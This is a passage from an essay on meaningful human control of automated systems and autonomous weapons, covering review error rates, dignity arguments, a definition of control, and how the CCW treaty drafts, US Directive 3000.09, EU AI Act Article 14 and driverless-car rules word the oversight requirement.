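In the second row, the company can stop reviewing payments because the software has become more reliable. Letting the original software pay invoices without review would have made it more autonomous, but would not have reduced the need for control. In the third row, the improved software makes as many mistakes as the original did because it handles ten times as many payments. Reviewing 89 per cent of them at a minute each would take about 1,480 hours a month, compared with 148 hours in the first row.

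The stakes matter as much as the error rate. Two wrong payments are a nuisance, and the bank may be able to reverse them. If the software set drug doses and a hospital could tolerate no serious errors, even reviewing all 10,000 doses from the original software would leave one serious error on average.

Reviewers must also be good at catching mistakes. If they catch less than 80 per cent, more than two of the ten still get through, even when everything is reviewed. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 14 per cent, and at that rate more than eight would get through.

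The company could save time by choosing which payments to review. If 90 per cent of the original software's errors occurred in the 1,000 payments to new suppliers, staff could review only those and let an average of 1.9 errors through. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions similarly reserve the strictest control for situations where a weapon is most likely to do harm.

Reviewing nothing in the second row would still be unwise, because nobody would notice if the error rate rose again. A low rate is also hard to establish. Staff would have to check about 30,000 payments without finding an error to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.01 per cent. A company can do that in a few months, but no army can test a weapon in 30,000 realistic battles. These rates are also averages, and a single software fault could misdirect hundreds of payments in an afternoon.

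### A right to a human decision

The calculation treats a mistake as bad only because of its results. But if people have a right to have a human decide whether they live or die, an 89 per cent chance that a human will decide doesn't satisfy that right, and neither does a very accurate machine.

The right is usually based on Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody may treat human beings as mere objects. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn's version of this argument. They accept that machines sometimes kill people by accident, but argue that giving a programmed machine the ability to "decide" to kill someone abandons the concept of human dignity.

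Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, develops the Kantian argument with the help of two later philosophers, Stephen Darwall and Robert Brandom. Darwall holds that moral obligations arise from demands that people make on one another as equals. Brandom holds that responsible agents must be able to give reasons for what they do and ask others for theirs. The argument runs roughly as follows:

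1. To be morally responsible, an agent must be able to recognise others as equals, answer their demands for reasons, and respond to blame.
2. A machine can't do this. It can produce outputs, but it doesn't commit itself to anything.
3. Only a morally responsible agent may have authority over human life and death.
4. It is therefore wrong to give a machine that authority, however advanced it is.

Some people will doubt the second premise, since language models already give reasons when challenged and revise their answers. Battaglia's argument depends on the claim that these models only simulate moral exchange, because they don't recognise anyone's authority to hold them to account. Many people would agree about present models, but it is harder to be sure that no machine could ever take part in real moral exchange.

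Even if all the premises are true, it is unclear which weapons the conclusion rules out. Battaglia wants people to keep "ultimate authority", and Wood could say that a commander who chooses a weapon's target type, area and hours has kept that authority. The commander can also give reasons to anyone who asks. To exclude such a weapon, the argument needs the further claim that authority means deciding about the particular people who will die.

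Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, argues that when an autonomous weapon selects a target, in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether that target should live or die, and that this absence of human intention is disrespectful. The philosopher Susanne Burri disagrees, comparing the weapon to a lion, which hunts its prey without disrespect. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that Burri reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate. The comparison also ignores that people sent the weapon and could have shown the target more respect, while nobody sends a lion.

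Another objection is that dying in agony from an imprecise weapon is hardly dignified. Ethik und Militär's *Human dignity and autonomous robotics what is the problem* suggests that weapons that killed more precisely and instantly might reduce violations of dignity. The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further and argues that not using autonomous weapons would be unethical if they could save lives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people already delegate life-and-death decisions to air defence networks, and that insisting on human control might preserve "moral purity" while allowing more harm.

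If an attack would kill ten civilians when a machine chose the targets and twelve when a person did, someone who cares only about results would clearly prefer the machine. A strict defender of the right to a human decision has to accept the two extra deaths, and would presumably have to accept two hundred. A more moderate defender could say that a human decision is worth some extra risk, but not unlimited risk. That view is easier to believe, but it makes the right one consideration among others, so error rates could still settle some cases.

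Public opinion surveys can measure support for the principle separately from worries about results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked people in nine countries whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms, and whether using them is morally unacceptable. None of these questions mentions how many civilians would die, so the answers can't show how many people would change their minds if machines killed fewer civilians. People are also less neatly divided over policy than over principle. Perišić (2025) finds that opponents of a complete ban don't necessarily think autonomous weapons respect human dignity, but prefer a different solution for other reasons.

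The dignity argument is strongest when a machine chooses which people to kill. It gives little reason to object to a machine that shoots down an uncrewed rocket, which supports Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defence against objects. It also counts against hasty human approval, because if people have a right to a human decision, an officer who glances at a screen for two seconds and presses "approve" does not respect that right.

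### Where control ends

Some arrangements leave people with so little control that it is unclear whether anyone has any. For these cases, it helps to use the general definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which describes control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. People want the sun to rise and it always does, but they don't control it, because it would rise whatever they did.

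On this account, people in control need to be able to change their goals. They also need a working loop in which they notice what is happening, decide what to do and act. Their means must be powerful enough for the problems they may meet, and anyone or anything working for them must pursue compatible goals. Nobody has all of this completely, so control is never absolute. People can also lack control at one level and have it at another. A delivery company doesn't steer its lorries, but it can still get parcels delivered on time.

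A town could have an automatic dam that keeps its reservoir exactly as full as the residents want, and that nobody can stop or adjust. Its builders set a goal and reliably achieved it, and the water level depended on what they did, so they were in control of it by Chin and colleagues' definition. This fits the earlier finding that a driverless car without a stop button could still track its passengers' reasons.

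Ten years later, rain is heavier, and the residents want the reservoir kept lower so that it can absorb floods. The dam still keeps it full. Chin and colleagues describe how failing to change a small goal can ruin a larger one, as when a tourist refuses to leave a blocked road and misses a flight. The town still has the water level it once chose, but it no longer controls its safety from floods.

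This matters more the longer people must wait before they can change course. Passengers in a cable car can't turn it round, but the ride lasts a few minutes and they needn't take it again. Their wishes and the weather will probably stay the same in that time. A dam may last a century, and both could change while it stands. A system that nobody can stop can therefore be under meaningful control for a short, predictable run, but for a long one somebody must be able to change its goals.

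Now suppose that the residents can switch the dam's software off whenever they like but can't evaluate it, because it opens and closes the gates according to forecasts that no one in the town can check. They have the power to act but don't know when to use it. If they switch the software off at random, they may succeed by chance, but Chin and colleagues don't count that as control. They also describe a person overseeing an assembly process too complex to follow, who can't decide what to do and so does nothing, which is a predictable failure of oversight.

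The residents may not need to understand the software if they can judge its results. If they see the river rising towards their houses, they have a good reason to intervene, but this helps only if they see it early enough to act. It also helps if switching the software off is safe, because they can then do so on suspicion alone. If the gates jam shut when the power goes off, the switch is almost useless. So the power to stop a system is enough for meaningful control only when people can recognise trouble in time, or when stopping does so little harm that they needn't be sure.

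Finally, suppose the town appoints a dam keeper whose contract makes them responsible for any flood, but who has no switch, gauge or way to reach the engineers. The keeper is like the person at the fire button, whom Crootof describes as a "human rubber stamp" and probably a legal and moral scapegoat. The researcher M. C. Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers.

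The keeper sets no goals and can't affect what happens, so by Chin and colleagues' definition they have no control. They can't catch failures, and they make no decision that could respect anyone's dignity. For accountability, Amoroso and Tamburrini want someone whom a court could *justly* convict, but the keeper would have a strong defence because they could have changed nothing. The town could make the dam's owner pay for flood damage without proving fault. That would compensate the victims, as insurance does, but it would give nobody control over the water.

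If the keeper could have refused the job until the town installed a gauge and a switch, they had a little power, and it might be fair to blame them for signing. But the engineers and officials who designed the dam had far more power, and when the keeper takes the blame, the designers can more easily avoid explaining why nobody could stop the flood.

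## How laws and treaty drafts word the requirement

Diplomats, defence officials and lawmakers have written rules for human control of autonomous systems, but they have mostly left the details open. It is as if a town that wanted to spare its dam keeper passed a by-law requiring a gauge and a switch, without saying how accurate the gauge must be, how quickly the switch must work or who has to watch.

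The longest effort to word the requirement concerns weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 lists five measures by which states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

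### Five measures and one weapon

Suppose a commander launches eight loitering weapons to destroy enemy air-defence radars. They circle for up to six hours over an area of 100 square kilometres, looking for vehicles that match a stored profile. Each weapon dives onto the first match it finds and destroys itself in the strike.

The December draft requires the weapons to operate under a responsible chain of command and control. A human must assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets, and there must be due regard for ethical considerations. The commander therefore can't leave the legal assessment to planning software, but the draft doesn't say when a human must make it. It might be enough that a lawyer approved this type of weapon for this type of mission a month earlier, or the commander might have to assess the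 specific hunt, in its location, on the day. Because the draft doesn't settle the dispute over individual attacks, both sides could sign it.

The people responsible for using the weapons must also be able to anticipate and control their effects "adequately". They can do this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Our commander has limited all four. So has a commander who sends weapons over a province of 10,000 square kilometres for 30 days, to strike up to 500 vehicles. Multiplying area by time gives a crude measure of how much each commander has to foresee:

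- 100 km² × 6 hours = 600 km²-hours
- 10,000 km² × 720 hours = 7,200,000 km²-hours

By this measure the mission over the province is 12,000 times larger, and only the word "adequately" might rule it out. The draft also doesn't specify whether the limit on engagements applies to a weapon, a launch or a whole operation. Each of the eight weapons strikes once, but the commander could launch eight more an hour later.

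Under the next measure, the system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. A weapon that found no radars and began searching for supply lorries instead would clearly break this rule. A harder case is a weapon whose program requires a 90 per cent match for most of the flight but accepts 75 per cent in the last half hour, when fuel is low. The commander approved the program, so arguably the system has changed nothing, yet it may attack a vehicle that it would have spared earlier. Someone would also have to decide what counts as significant. Hepworth and colleagues' ground vehicle, for instance, exceeded its detour limit by only two percentage points. In September 2026, in den Bosch told the experts that he now used "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous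 (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, session transcript), but "material" seems about as ambiguous.

The draft then requires that people can deactivate the weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons contain a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising themselves. Because of the "or", a timer is enough. If a ceasefire begins in the second hour, the commander may have no way to recall the weapons, and they can keep searching for targets for four more hours without breaching this measure. The draft therefore doesn't require contemporaneous control and is closer to the 1907 rule on drifting mines, which relied on a time limit.

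Finally, states should confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, to reduce the risk to civilians. The commander has to set the perimeter, but it may still contain a village. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats this measure as a restriction to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which remain military whatever they are doing. A civilian bus is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, and it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes. The radar vehicles would qualify as targets under this restriction. Read literally, it would rule out weapons that target people, because soldiers are not objects.

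The draft presents all five measures as examples of what states "should" do. A government could therefore choose other measures and still say it had ensured human control.

### How "meaningful" gave way

In 2025, in den Bosch asked the delegations whether the law of war always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, and whether, by using the term "context-appropriate", they were accepting that people can sometimes exercise control more indirectly, such as before the weapon selects anything. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists both questions. Unlike "meaningful", which suggests a threshold that every use of a weapon has to reach, "context-appropriate" suggests that the amount and timing of control may vary. Governments that want a human to judge each attack could therefore accept the new phrase, and so could governments that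 rely on limits set in advance.

The phrase also joins two vocabularies. American officials have written about "judgment" since 2012, while campaigners and the Red Cross speak of "control".

Supporters of the word "meaningful" noticed that it had disappeared. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September 2026 session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Even the word "human" was then disputed. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session, Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Ireland had proposed edits on the same point, according to another United Nations transcript.

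They seem to have lost. The following week, diplomats met to prepare for a conference of all the treaty's members. The United Nations' transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records delegates from the United States, Brazil and Singapore all describing the agreed concepts as "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" may apply only to the judgement, so a government could argue that an automatic cut-out supplies the control, provided that a person supplied the judgement at some earlier stage.

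Before the experts adopted the wording, Türkiye's delegate put on record that its references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. The delegate also said they should not require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use, according to the United Nations transcript of the final afternoon. Italy said that people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". This is a sensible clarification for people who think limits set in advance are enough, but the new wording provides little help to those who wanted "meaningful" to exclude the person at the fire button, because any government can call its own arrangements appropriate to their context.

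### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

The sharper dispute was over four words that describe the weapon. A commander can tell beforehand what a *predictable* loitering weapon will attack. A *reliable* one performs the same way on every mission. Investigators can reconstruct what a *traceable* one did and who ordered it. If an *explainable* one mistakes an ambulance for a radar vehicle, someone can work out why.

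None of the four words appears in the December draft. By July 2026 the draft report required all four qualities. The ICRC urged states to keep them, arguing that, together with a ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, they put into practice the existing law against indiscriminate attacks. Human Rights Watch also asked delegates to keep them. But on 3 September, in den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not think the terms in that paragraph were agreed language in the law of war or had a shared interpretation. He tried adding an explanation of their meaning in this context, but the experts adopted their report the next day without the terms.

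Brazil complained that references to reliability, predictability and traceability had been in "all the previous versions". That is not quite right, given the December draft, but the most recent versions did include them. Cuba called all four qualities crucial to any system of meaningful control.

The objectors had a point about the law, since the treaties on armed conflict mostly regulate what attackers do rather than how their weapons work internally. But an attacker who must anticipate the effects of an attack needs a fairly predictable weapon, whether or not a text mentions predictability. Traceability and explainability have less legal support, because a commander could foresee a weapon's effects well enough to launch it lawfully and still be unable to find out afterwards why it went wrong.

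The deletion also weakens the case for relying on limits set in advance. In Wood's account, the user has to know a weapon's weaknesses before planning around them. If nobody has to show that the weapon is predictable, the commander may carefully set limits on target type, area and duration for a weapon that doesn't reliably stay within them.

### What the experts kept

The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement of 128 countries on 5 September, as Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. In den Bosch called the result "monumental". The report defines the weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them, and contains a requirement of control and human judgement with measures for exercising it. It also includes steps to reduce risks over a weapon's life and provisions on responsibility. Much else had changed since December:

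| Subject | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon changes its own mission | It should not be able to do so significantly without a human | France lists limits on this among the missing elements |
| Effects that people can't anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Brazil says the report does not recognise this prohibition |
| Making or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | The chair removed the paragraph |
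| Targets | Military objects only | The July draft had no such restriction, and the ICRC asked for it back |
| Knowledge of the weapon | Commanders and operators understand its capabilities and limits | It must be possible to understand its use and effects |

The limit on changing missions was probably removed in the last few hours of the talks. Türkiye was still discussing it on the final afternoon, when it stated for the record that the limit would not prevent a weapon from navigating or protecting itself within parameters a human had authorised. A week later, France said the limit was absent.

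Some delegations would not accept "shall" in the paragraph on manufacture because it sounds like treaty language. In den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have, so he took the paragraph out and left the subject for future negotiations.

The last row matters most to supervisors. In den Bosch explained that understanding is "difficult to ensure", so the text would instead ensure that the weapon *can* be understood. That is a realistic aim for a diplomat, but operators may still not understand the weapon. The US Army could have explained to Patriot crews that the system misclassified aircraft, yet the crew that shot down the British Tornado didn't know enough to doubt the system.

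States praised the definition more often than any other part. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers any combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target with lethal results without a human operator intervening. In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its designers meant it for.

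He also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group that the attack's planners have themselves identified. The eight loitering weapons search for a category, radar vehicles, so the definition covers them. If the staff had found a particular column of radars and fired the same weapons at it, the attack would apparently fall outside the definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar distinction when they exempt a salvo of missiles fired at a known line of tanks.

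Sari doubts that the definition is clear enough for modern forces. Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the adopted wording requires only that they operate together. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and any of several weapons strike it. The combination may change from one attack to the next. Sari warns that equipment that is not a weapon could then count as part of one. If nobody could list a system's parts in advance, it would also be hard for a commander to limit it or for a lawyer to review it.

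### Two more years

The member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted to finish in 2027.

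On 21 November the conference gave the experts until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument. According to Jurist, a legal news service, states will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, so they will negotiate the wording without knowing whether it will bind them. The conference kept something like Schialer's timetable but not the commitment to a protocol.

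The United States preferred voluntary norms to new treaty prohibitions. It welcomed the September report and praised its treatment of human judgement, but said experts still needed time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they comply.

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but would leave "specific forms and methods of such control" to each state. If states adopted that position, a treaty could require human control without excluding anything. Article 36 made the same complaint about the British pledge in 2013.

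The Red Cross wants binding rules and regretted the outcome. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature, both of which the experts' draft lacked. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of unlawfully striking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons once they existed.

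Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a treaty. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disagreements, and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the September text weaker than the progress that led to it, but sufficient to start negotiations from.

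Singapore made the best argument for waiting when it said that a treaty is hardly effective if the states that build and use these weapons don't join it. Most states joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty even though the United States, Russia and China did not. But several of Russia's neighbours have recently left it because they fear Russia's army, which never accepted the ban. A rule about human control could come under the same pressure if one side in a war thought that following it would mean losing.

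### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US defence department has had its own rule, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unlike the UN draft, the directive binds the department's staff.

A team that wanted to build the eight loitering weapons would probably need approval from senior officials before starting development and again before putting them into service. It would have to design the weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that couldn't do so would have to break off or request further input from an operator. The commander would have to use the weapons with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

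The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks while an operator supervises. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly allow less human control for missile defence. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive doesn't define an appropriate level. In a 2018 working paper for the UN experts, the US delegation explained that this was deliberate, because no fixed level suits every weapon, form of warfare and function. That is reasonable, since an operator defending a ship from missiles should not have to work in the same way as one hunting radars near a village. But someone has to decide what the standard is in each case, and here the department decides for itself. An outsider who thought the commander of the loitering weapons had exercised too little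 judgement could not point to a number of minutes, an area or a type of information that the directive requires.

The rule is also mainly about design. A weapon can *allow* its operator to exercise judgement even if the operator has no time to do so or has learned to trust whatever appears on the screen. Those in charge of the weapon's crew have to address these problems through training and procedures, which the directive also requires.

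### Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

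For the software that scores job interviews, the recruiter who oversees it must be able to:

- understand what the software can and can't do, and monitor it
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its scores
- interpret a score correctly
- decide not to use the software, or disregard or reverse its result
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt.

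Under Article 26, the employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties cover most of what a supervisor needs, and they would rule out the dam keeper with no gauge or switch. The main omission is time. A recruiter who has to confirm 500 scores before lunch may have every power on the list and use none of them. The employer's duty of support could perhaps be read to include enough time, but Article 14 sets no minimum time per candidate and no share of wrong rejections that the recruiter must catch. It also requires only that recruiters be aware of automation bias, so a company could meet that requirement with a training slide even if its recruiters still defer to the scores.

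Article 14's one definite rule covers systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This exception can exclude many of the situations where a false match would do the most harm. Even where the rule applies, two people who both trust the software may make the same mistake.

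The word "commensurate" in Article 14 implies that more autonomy calls for more oversight, other things being equal. A company that automates a task usually wants less oversight as autonomy increases. The article doesn't say how to balance autonomy against risk, so a provider might argue that a highly autonomous but very accurate system needs little supervision. A regulator could answer that high average accuracy doesn't help the applicants whom the system rejects by mistake.

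Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even once it applies, Article 14 would probably not cover the secretary agent that turned away students, because sorting one person's email is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

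### Cars with no driver to supervise them

American road safety rules used to assume a human driver. In 2016 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver if nobody in the car could drive it. This solved only part of the problem, because the braking standard still required a foot-operated control.

In *Automated Vehicles 3.0* (2018), the US transport department announced that it would interpret "driver" and "operator" to include automated systems, and that its rules for commercial lorries would no longer assume that the driver is human or that a human is on board. In 2022 the safety regulator revised its crash-protection standards to allow for vehicles built without steering wheels or other manual controls.

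A passenger in such a car has no duty to supervise it, unlike the driver of a partly automated one. Instead, the rules provide control before the journey by requiring the manufacturer to meet the vehicle standards, and after it by requiring the companies responsible to report certain crashes to the regulator.

Some states have required a remote operator for driverless cars. California's 2018 rules for testing cars with nobody at the wheel required a communication link to a remote operator, who could monitor the car and talk to its passengers. The rules allowed, but did not require, the operator to be able to drive the car or bring it to a safe stop. A company could therefore comply even if its operator had no way to stop the car.
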